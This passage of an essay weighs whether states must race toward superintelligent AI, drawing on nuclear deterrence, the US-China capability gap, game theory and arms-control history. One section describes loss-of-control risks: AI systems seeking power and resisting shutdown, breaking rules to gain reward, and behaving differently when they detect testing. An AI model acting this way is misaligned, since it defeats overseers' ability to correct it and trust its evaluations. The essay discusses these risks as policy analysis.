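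Fearon infers that an AI power would need either a strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. To disarm a well-prepared rival, it would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them in real conditions. If the rival has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it destroys all 100 only about 37 per cent of the time. Even at 99.9 per cent, at least one weapon survives about one time in ten, and that weapon could destroy one of the attacker's cities.

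The defender can also make an attack harder by adding decoys, cutting command systems off more strictly from outside networks, and choosing routes with a random process that no computer can predict without access to it. If AI made it easy to find submarines in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep some of theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. A missile shield would give rivals a reason to develop manoeuvring missiles or smuggle bombs in by other means. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds, but points out that a country facing one would have worse problems than the threat to its nuclear forces.

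If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that comes second in AI would probably survive. It would be easier to coerce, but only up to a point. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can outbid the other by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Either China or America could therefore resist the other's threats on matters it considered vital. An AI lead would help more in disputes over territory that the weaker side cared less about, or in the early stages of a war over Taiwan.

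Countries without nuclear weapons have no such protection, and Fearon expects AI to make ordinary armies better at taking or holding territory. So the survival argument may be strongest for countries that have no chance of winning the race. Brazil has more reason than China to worry that someone else's AI could end its independence. A Japanese official could reasonably want the United States to stay ahead to keep Japan safe, but Washington couldn't honestly present a danger to an ally as a threat to America's own existence.

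Fearon's argument is weakest on timing. Countermeasures take time to build, and he accepts that their speed and effectiveness depend on politics and organisation. A navy might need years to redesign its submarine patrols, while a rival with self-improving AI might need only months to find the submarines. He also accepts that countermeasures could be expensive and dangerous, and that fear of a first strike could make a crisis worse. These problems are good reasons to strengthen the deterrent before anyone has a large lead. A state that can protect itself by hiding its missiles better also has a less harmful option than racing, which weakens its plea of necessity.

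### Copying and catching up

A lead also has to last long enough to use. In 2025, *Against racing to AGI* argued that AI companies could not stop a determined and well-funded state from stealing their models. On a five-level security scale, whose top level would defeat the most serious operations by such states, it placed the companies at level two or three and described them as very unlikely to reach level four within a few months. A rival that stole the leading model could wipe out much of a lead at once, though it would still need skilled engineers and enough chips to run and improve the model.

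Rivals can also learn without stealing anything. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Competitors could still tell from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson use this case to argue that going faster often helps competitors. They also describe distillation, in which engineers train one model on another's answers. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

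American companies have since strengthened their defences against distillation. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese company Moonshot's latest model, 佘 (2026) replies that Moonshot improved it anyway, so copying can't fully explain China's progress. That seems plausible, though we can't tell from the model's release how much Moonshot had already learned from American models.

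Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in some technologies have lasted for decades, including stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, public access to models and staff who change jobs. But a government that wanted a decisive advantage could keep its best model secret. Rivals couldn't query it or learn from its release, so they would have to rely on spies and their own research. Fast copying of commercial products is therefore only moderate evidence that rivals could quickly copy a secret military system.

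Arbel and Tokson argue more broadly that the AI race has no finish line. The race to the Moon ended when someone landed there, but an AI lead would need constant renewal. They think a country could make its victory permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. This is a strong objection to American talk of "winning", because few voters have agreed to a war of conquest against China. But it does much less to reassure an official in either country who fears that the other side would be willing to fight such a war. Arbel and Tokson also accept that superintelligence could bring enormous advantages, and they object to racing for it mainly because nobody yet knows how to make it safe.

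Mateusz doubts that even a very powerful state could impose its will on others without causing morally unacceptable harm, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. These wars support his view only in part. They suggest that a stronger army cannot easily change another country's values, but a state could fail to survive even if the country that defeated it never achieved its aims. Saddam Hussein's government fell within weeks of the 2003 invasion, and foreigners then ran Iraq for more than a year.

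The early nuclear age is a better precedent for the sceptics. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union survived and took control of much of eastern Europe. Drexel himself notes that America's nuclear advantage was short. An advocate of racing could answer that America had few bombs in those years and chose not to use them to disarm its rival. The first state with superintelligence might have greater means or show less restraint.

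### The gap in late 2026

By current figures, the best Chinese models are a few months behind the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with publicly available closed models. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a closed model had reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

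The lag can change quickly. It was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, then rose to 93 over the next 29 days because it grows by one day each day between releases. The research group Epoch AI, which uses a different index, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, puts it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. Epoch AI's October estimate is also longer for cybersecurity than its general average. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the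 Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, though Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The cybersecurity comparison bears most directly on survival, because an AI power might disable a rival's defences by hacking.

China is much further behind in computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted its cooling units on satellite images, worked out how much electricity its computers could use, and estimated which Huawei chips would fill the buildings. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in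 Tennessee.

Comparing two sites can mislead, but national figures also show the United States ahead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, mainly because of export controls.

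Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which estimates of computing power inside China leave out. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Even the first figure is about twelve times the estimate for the site in Inner Mongolia. But Washington may cut off some of this capacity. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on press reports, the American government and AI companies acted simultaneously in November against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. Parekh puts the American lead at nine months, three times Raschka's figure.

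### Why these figures don't settle the question

Surprisingly, a country with a seventh of America's computing power can stay within a few months of it. Better methods, copying and rented chips probably all help, and if they keep helping as much, a lasting lead will be hard to get. But computing power could matter more once AI systems do most of the research, because each artificial researcher needs chips to run on. A country with seven times as many chips could run seven times as many artificial researchers. A small gap between models could then widen quickly if progress depended mainly on the number of researchers, but extra researchers would help less if it depended on slow experiments, new factories or electricity.

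The published comparisons also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with such models. A government trying to dominate its rivals would presumably use its best model, even if that model had never been released. So the gap that matters for survival might be larger than 93 days, or smaller if China also has better models than it has released.

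A gap in test scores doesn't show what one state could do to another. A state with a three-month lead might be able to disable a badly protected command system, but might not be able to find every submarine even with a three-year lead. *Against racing to AGI* cites research on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, suggesting that states rarely turn them into military dominance quickly. States still have to manufacture weapons and train people to use them. That history is less useful if AI can also speed up manufacturing, but robotics has so far improved more slowly than software.

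Someone who believes second place would be fatal should become less confident if Chinese companies keep matching American models within a few months even after AI has taken over most of the research, or if the best available AI fails to track submarines in realistic exercises. A sceptic should start to worry if each new generation of models leaves the rival further behind, especially if theft and copying no longer close the gap. A test in which an AI system broke into a well-isolated nuclear command network would be even stronger evidence, because Fearon's argument depends on such networks being defensible.

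Most of this evidence would be secret, so the public would have to rely on indirect signs. If nuclear powers suddenly started moving their missiles more often, building decoys or keeping more submarines at sea, they would probably have seen something that worried them. If those precautions worked, the same evidence would also support Fearon's view that a threatened state can protect its deterrent. An official whose real concern is whether the United States or China leads the world would learn very little from these signs, because a country can lose that leadership while its deterrent remains secure.

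## What follows if the race itself threatens survival?

A secure nuclear deterrent protects a state from its rival, but not from an AI system that escapes its makers' control, and it may not prevent a war that starts by mistake. If racing for the lead makes such disasters much more likely, even a government that cares only about survival has a reason to hold back. Some of the best-known realists faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when the hydrogen bomb made it possible for one war to destroy every country that fought in it.

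### Realists and the hydrogen bomb

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. He traced the dilemma to the way states live together rather than to human wickedness, so he did not think they were bound to fight. 员欣依 (2015) writes in *从“安全困境”走向安全与生存* that Herz later separated a nuclear dilemma from a wider dilemma about survival. He recommended "holding" for the first, which meant keeping the rivalry stable while both sides looked for something better, and "universalism" for the second, which asks each country to treat humanity's survival as part of its own interest. Van Munster and Sylvest, in *Reclaiming nuclear politics*, count him among the "nuclear realists" of about 1952 to 1963, who thought modern liberal societies would destroy themselves unless they changed radically.

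Reinhold Niebuhr had long doubted that world government was possible. Niebuhr (1942) described the wartime debate between idealists, who wanted a world government, and realists, who doubted that anyone could set one up. In 1949 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that a government can do little to create the sense of community it depends on. But he also recognized the effect of the new weapons, writing in an essay carried by Providence (2024) that technical progress has created "a potential world community" and that people live in anxiety while they wait for a real one.

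*Glimmer of a New Leviathan* (2003), by the historian Campbell Craig, traces this change of mind. It describes how Niebuhr, Morgenthau and Waltz taught Americans about the harsher realities of power, and how atomic weapons then threatened to make their teaching absurd. Morgenthau had held that a statesman must be ready to fight for the survival of the people in his care, but a thermonuclear war would kill those people. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (Craig 2008) reports that around 1960 both Morgenthau and Niebuhr concluded that a world state had become logically necessary. Neither had an answer to the problem that Washington and Moscow would never have agreed to one.

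According to *Echoes of a Forgotten Past*, a review essay, this has long "baffled" Morgenthau's readers, who find it hard to reconcile with the rest of his work. Scheuerman, in *Hans Morgenthau*, presents him as a powerful critic of the system of states who defended the idea of a world state. Rösch adds that Morgenthau knew nobody could create one in the foreseeable future. These positions are consistent, since a world state can be needed even when nobody is able to create it. But advice that a government cannot follow is of little use to it, and can tempt people to desperate remedies. Craig recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell once argued for war against the Soviet Union as the only way to get a world government.

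Waltz drew the opposite conclusion from the same weapons. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* explains that Waltz thought nuclear deterrence was essentially a perfect defence, because everyone can see how catastrophic a nuclear war would be. The record so far supports Waltz, though the Cuban missile crisis came close to nuclear war. Deterrence has to fail only once to cause a catastrophe, and it may take more than eighty years to fail.

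Waltz's answer transfers badly to AI, even if he was right about nuclear weapons. Deterrence works on leaders who can foresee what will happen if they attack. An official who approves a bigger training run isn't attacking anyone and may believe the new system will be safe, so the threat of retaliation can't stop her from approving a dangerous one by mistake.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

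Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would expose a state to three dangers: its rival may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of AI altogether.

At most one country can win a race to superintelligence. Advocates of racing worry about being overtaken and infer that their country should go faster, but if China is not yet racing and an American sprint persuades it to start, the United States could become more likely to lose. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes "almost entirely" from people and organisations associated with the United States. His conclusion seems too strong, given what DeepSeek's founder told his investors in private, but it may well be right about the Chinese government.

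A race could cause a war in several ways. It would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Rivals may disagree about who is ahead, so both might enter a confrontation expecting to win. A state that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might also attack first. Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that last possibility. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or America bombing a nuclear power's data centres over what looks like harmless research. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and an obvious leap in a rival's AI might frighten it more.

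Losing control of an AI system is a new danger. Engineers train these systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but different goals can produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards. A system with goals its makers did not intend is called misaligned, and it can do harm without hating anyone. Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants living where an engineer wants to build a dam.

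Rendall and colleagues point out that the usual argument for expecting trouble from advanced AI resembles structural realism. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, and a system can't pursue its goal after being switched off, so a capable AI system may seek power and resist shutdown whatever its final goal. People who feared this would want to shut the system down early, and the system might act first to prevent it. The result would be a security dilemma between people and a machine. A superintelligence that won this contest would also end anarchy among states, since it would have power over all of them.

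It is unclear how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. James Fearon, who defends nuclear deterrence, doubts that anyone can usefully define something nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. The reply is fair, but it gives no reason to think the probability is high.

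The events of 2026 are better evidence. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems already break rules meant to constrain them, citing investigations of the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed Dario Amodei, and of an incident at the UK AI Security Institute. The systems break these rules in pursuit of reward. Training rewards only roughly measure what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently, which makes good test results less reassuring.

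The attack on Hugging Face did minimal damage, but that may be because the models involved were not yet capable of much worse. If so, a race to make models more capable as fast as possible would remove that protection. The evidence doesn't settle how great the danger is. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

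### Why a race makes control harder

A racing state has less time for safety work at every stage. If a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, or to use it in their own work, before a more powerful one replaces it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that testing loses much of its value. A test that finds a model dangerous helps only if someone can then stop, and a state determined to be first will find stopping very hard.

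Advocates of racing can answer that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slower development would also slow their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this. But they list five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and better control over a model's goals would directly remove only one, a takeover by misaligned AI. Someone could still use an obedient system to seize power. A frightened rival could start a preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions could cause society to collapse, or people could gradually hand over so much to machines that they no longer governed themselves. Legislatures and diplomats have to deal with most of these, and they can't speed up their work to match the laboratories.

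Several small risks can add up. If each of these five risks had an independent 3 per cent chance of happening, there would be about a 14 per cent chance that at least one did. The 3 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the risks may not be fully independent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner hoped the United States would race ahead first and then use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan depends on China accepting American superintelligence without attacking first, and on Washington caring enough about safety to use its lead that way. They doubt the Trump administration does, and a lead that isn't used for safety gives no protection against losing control of AI.

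### The payoffs of racing and holding back

Someone can accept all of this and still think a state has to race. On this argument, both states might prefer a world without a race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present it with made-up payoffs, which they change in three steps as they add their own arguments. Each number is one state's payoff, and only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

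| View of the race | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racer's view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than racers think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning also brings less than they hope | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

On the racer's view, a state gets 4 instead of 3 by racing against a rival that holds back, and 2 instead of 0 by racing against one that races, so it should race either way. Lowering the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 doesn't change this, because 1 is still better than 0. Persuading a government that a race is dangerous therefore isn't enough, since it may race anyway for fear of being left behind.

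The third row adds doubts about whether a winner would gain a decisive advantage. Racing alone is now worth 3, the same as mutual restraint, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is "no longer the dominant strategy". That is true only in the strict sense, which requires a strategy to do better whatever the rival does. Racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. Two states that both held back would have no reason to switch if each was completely sure of the other, but even a 1 per cent chance that the rival races makes racing the better choice, worth 2.98 against 2.97 for restraint.

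The American Joint Chiefs of Staff reasoned in much the same way in 1946, when Washington was considering international control of atomic energy. According to Craig, they thought even a 99 per cent guarantee against Soviet cheating was not good enough.

Raising the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 makes a much bigger difference. A state now does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. At even odds, holding back is worth 2.5 and racing 2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the other to leave. Mutual racing is still stable, because neither state wants to hold back alone, but each now has a good reason to look for a way to end the race.

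The 5 stands for what rivals could gain by cooperating, such as shared safety research, common tests and a lower risk of war. Two governments that slowed down in secret, still suspicious of each other, would get little of that. So the last row gives a reason to seek an agreement, but it doesn't show that the two sides could reach one.

These payoffs may also understate the case for restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory, but leave this out of their numbers. If a mutual race were worth −1, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they think no rival is certain to race and because a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

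Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes whether countries are racing from whether racing is in their interest, two questions that people often conflate. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city that sees its neighbour hurrying learns nothing from that about what the horses contain.

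### How bad would losing control have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, calculate when a self-interested state should pause. In their model, two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Four quantities describe the contest:

- The capability gap is the front-runner's lead, and is zero when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing.
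- The cost of losing control, C, is a multiple of the value of a safe win.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is high when even a clear leader can't be confident of winning.

They assume that a state has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins by racing, and no chance if it wins after pausing. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. In one such survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. A survey of opinion can't measure such a risk, so the figure is little more than an informed guess.

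If losing control would be harmful enough, both states pause whatever the other does, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony. If the harm would be small, both race, which they call Preemption. In the intermediate case, Trust, each pauses only if it expects the other to. When one state is well ahead, there can also be Subversion, in which the front-runner pauses for fear of a catastrophe and the laggard cuts corners to overtake it.

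Take two level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. One that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82 per cent. It should nevertheless pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))L − 1,

where r is the risk from racing and L is its chance of losing when both make the same choice. With r = 0.15 and L = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or 1.59. It should pause even against a racing rival if

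C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r)(e^(r/σ) − 1)L − 1,

which comes to 8.86. So the two states are in Preemption when C is below 1.59, in Safe Harmony when it is at least 8.86, and in Trust between the two.

We set the value of a safe win at W = 1, a safe victory by the rival at 0, and a catastrophe at −C. If C is 3, the drop from the rival's domination to losing control is three times as large as the drop from winning to the rival's domination. The expected payoffs for one state are then as follows.

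| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

A state with these payoffs should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 48 per cent likely to pause. That much trust would be hard for China and the United States to reach, but it is far below the certainty required when a state values mutual restraint and racing alone equally.

Pausing becomes easier to justify when the prize is smaller or the outcome is harder to predict. If W falls to 0.7, the threshold for pausing alongside a pausing rival drops from 1.59 to 0.81. If W stays at 1 but σ rises to 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.76, because a sprint then does less to improve a state's chances. Doubts about decisive advantage therefore strengthen the case for a pause, even for officials who have no sympathy for the rival.

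The result is less comfortable when one state has a lead. If C stays at 3 but one state has a capability gap of 0.2 in its favour, it has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader should now pause even if the laggard races, although that cuts its chance to 62 per cent, because its main worry is the catastrophe. The laggard should race, since doing so raises its chance of winning from 12 per cent to 38. If America is ahead, as most of the evidence suggests, American officials are most likely to fear this outcome, in which they pause and their rival races. Yet on this calculation America should still pause, although most of them conclude the opposite.

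Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify a great deal. They assume that the states choose only once, that the contest ends when one of them builds superintelligence, and that a pause removes all the risk. A real pause might only postpone the risk. If researchers learned little during it, the states would face much the same danger when it ended.

They also think governments are becoming more afraid of losing control, which would bring a pause closer. Their evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024, including the safety summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the evidence is a weak guide to what the US government now believes.

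### Assumptions that defeat the race

A leader may reject the value of C and the 15 per cent. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) avoids arguing over such numbers by starting from what advocates of racing already believe. To justify a race to superintelligence, an advocate must believe that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first.

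If both beliefs are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and have a strong reason to attack or sabotage it before it succeeded. Chinese leaders who didn't understand the stakes might not attack, but they wouldn't be racing either. A project that size would also be hard to hide. China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be very close and America would have no spare time for safety. The American lead would also disappear if spies kept China close behind.

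The same beliefs imply that losing control of AI would be worse and more likely. A system that could overpower every army on earth could also overpower the government that built it. AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to give one country a decisive advantage before others caught up, leaving engineers little time to check whether their safeguards still worked.

Katzke and Futerman also warn those who want to race for democracy's sake that whoever controlled the system would have as large an advantage over other Americans as over China. A president, a general or a company could use it to take power, and a project run quickly and in secret would leave Congress and the courts little chance to prevent that.

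The argument is strongest against people who expect one sudden and decisive breakthrough. It is much weaker against competition for better chips, cheaper models or market share. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Huang Ping's fears about China's technological sovereignty, for example, don't depend on a decisive military advantage.

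It also doesn't show that a state should stop whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a realist government still goes ahead. In it, American officials think that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if they don't. They regard Chinese domination and loss of control as equally bad. They therefore build it, because a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome is better than 20 per cent.

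An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese system to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, because restraint would then be safer even for officials who thought domination as bad as extinction. The decision could also reverse if officials thought extinction was worse. If China would also lose control one time in ten, American restraint would lead to domination in 18 cases out of 100 and to loss of control in 2, while going ahead would lead to loss of control in 10. Restraint is the better choice if losing control is more than 2.25 times as bad as domination.

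Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a problem of trust, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. Leonard Dung helped write three of the works that reach similar conclusions, and two of Roussel's co-authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The agreement among these works is therefore weaker support than agreement among independent researchers would be. Readers can still check the arithmetic, and the disagreement is mostly about which numbers to use.

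### Where self-interest stops

An amoral realist can accept every argument for restraint given so far. Roussel and colleagues ask only what serves each state, and a government that cared nothing for foreigners could pause to protect itself, just as it checks its own nuclear reactors. We therefore can't infer from a pause whether the government had a duty to pause.

The difference between moral and self-interested reasons against racing would matter if the state that created the danger no longer faced it. Suppose a country developed a vaccine against any disease its AI might help someone engineer, but had only enough for its own population. Its risk from racing would fall sharply, and self-interest might favour racing. People abroad would be in as much danger as before, so McMahan's basic duty not to endanger strangers and Beitz's demand that a government count foreigners' lives would still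 weigh against it.

Self-interest also gives little guidance to a leader who thinks the risk is small. Roussel and colleagues' model ties a faster sprint to a higher risk, so it doesn't cover a leader who expects to gain all the speed at hardly any risk. If we adapt their formula so that racing still raises her chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent but carries only a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, she should pause alongside a pausing rival only if C is at least about 38. A leader who believes that extinction would be a thousand times worse than foreign domination would still pause, but one who thinks it ten times worse would race, with no mistake in her reasoning. Her critics would have to show that the risk is higher than she thinks, which is hard when nobody can measure it with much confidence.

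A leader may also refuse to treat losing control of AI as worse than losing to the enemy. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return in an AI race. If a leader rates the two outcomes as equally bad, C is 0. In the example of two evenly matched states, she should then join a rival in pausing only if racing carried roughly a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe. No one can correct her by appealing to self-interest, because she is already following it, given what she values.

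The race weakens the plea of necessity. A government that swaps the danger of conquest for a similar danger of extinction leaves its own people under threat and extends the threat to countries that had no part in the quarrel. If the race really did make its people safer, the government could still plead necessity, but it would have to show that neither an agreement nor a better-protected deterrent would have worked.

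The physicist Arthur Compton faced a similar choice during the Second World War, when scientists considered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman recount that he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. An American official who prefers death to Chinese domination may make that choice for herself, but about 96 per cent of the people she would put at risk live outside the United States, and many of them have never had any say over which great power leads the world.

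## Can rivals restrain each other without a common government?

For Hobbes, a state's duty to keep a limit is suspended while it has no assurance that its rivals will keep it too. Evidence that rivals can restrain each other therefore changes what a state owes, for a Hobbesian. Fear can provide this assurance even without goodwill. If China kept to a cap on AI training runs only because it feared how America would respond to a violation, America would still have grounds to expect compliance and could no longer justify ignoring the cap by citing doubts about China.

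Beitz's examples of rules that states follow without a world police force came mostly from trade, the post and diplomacy. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) discusses a much harder case, restraint between enemies at war. On quiet stretches of the Western Front in the First World War, British and German soldiers who faced each other for weeks stopped shelling each other at mealtimes, because whoever shelled first would soon be shelled in return. Their generals disapproved and eventually broke up the practice by ordering raids.

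### How a threat of retaliation can work

In the racer's view of AI, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If the two states choose only once, each does better by racing. Suppose instead that they choose every year, and each announces that it will hold back until the other races, then race forever.

A state that breaks the limit gains 4 − 3 = 1 this year and loses 3 − 2 = 1 in every later year. Let δ be the value it places on a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. Restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, and a breach is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

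δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2.

A state that values next year's payoff at 80 per cent of this year's gets a total of 15 from restraint and 12 from a breach. At 30 per cent, it gets about 4.3 from restraint and 4.9 from a breach, so it cheats. This weight on the future, δ, is low for impatient leaders and for leaders who think the contest will be over in a year or two.

This calculation shows that restraint can last, but not that it will begin, because when two states are already racing, neither has a reason to stop alone. The result also depends on the sizes of the payoffs, which are invented.

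Slow detection makes restraint harder. If a breach stays hidden for four years, the cheater collects a payoff of 4 each year before anyone retaliates, so the discount factor δ must be at least 0.84. Faster inspection can therefore sustain restraint between much less patient rivals.

A decisive strategic advantage could make the threat of retaliation useless. Suppose one secret breach gives the cheating state permanent dominance, worth 4 a year, and leaves its rival unable to respond. If restraint is worth 3 a year, cheating is better however much the state cares about the future, and the more it cares, the more tempting cheating becomes.

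In practice a cheat could rarely be sure of winning. Let q be the chance that a breach succeeds before the other side notices, and assume that a cheat who fails faces an endless race. Restraint is still the better choice if

q ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ).

With δ at 0.9, a state has no incentive to breach the limit secretly unless the breach has more than about a 44 per cent chance of success. But the other state would get 0 forever if the breach succeeded, and it might well refuse to accept even a 10 per cent risk of that.

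### The record of arms control

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. A test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive dust, which aircraft can collect far from the site, and an American plane had detected the first Soviet test this way in 1949. Small underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered three, so the negotiators left underground tests out. The three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere but continued underground for nearly three decades, so the treaty reduced radioactive fallout much more than it slowed the arms race.

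The first missile treaties relied on satellites to check compliance. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Soviet leaders insisted for years that it was legal, then admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to tear it down. Under a 1987 treaty, the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and posted inspectors outside each other's factories. But being able to check a limit doesn't keep it in force once a government no longer wants it. The 1987 treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

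No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and if one did, everyone would know almost at once. Nina Tannenwald (2007), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that moral revulsion helps explain this restraint, since American leaders held back even against enemies without nuclear weapons, as in Vietnam. A realist can answer that those leaders feared a wider war or a dangerous precedent. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, found that many Americans would support a nuclear strike on a terrorist target if it worked better than conventional weapons. That weakens the case for a taboo among the public, though Tannenwald's evidence is mainly about leaders.

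The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme only in 1992. Violations were hard to detect because the convention provided for no inspectors and the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon.

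The Soviet violation is the sceptics' best example, because AI, like biology, has both peaceful and military uses. It also shows that a state can sometimes keep a limit alone and survive. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and kept to that decision, and its nuclear weapons still protected it from conquest. Soviet cheating gravely endangered people everywhere, but it didn't give Moscow a decisive advantage.

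These cases suggest that states mostly keep limits when others can detect a breach, but the cases are few and governments chose which limits to accept. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, warn that compliance may look good because treaties often require little more than what states would have done anyway. The ban on atmospheric tests partly fits that description, but the destruction of 2,700 working missiles fits it less well.

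### What Washington and Beijing have put on record

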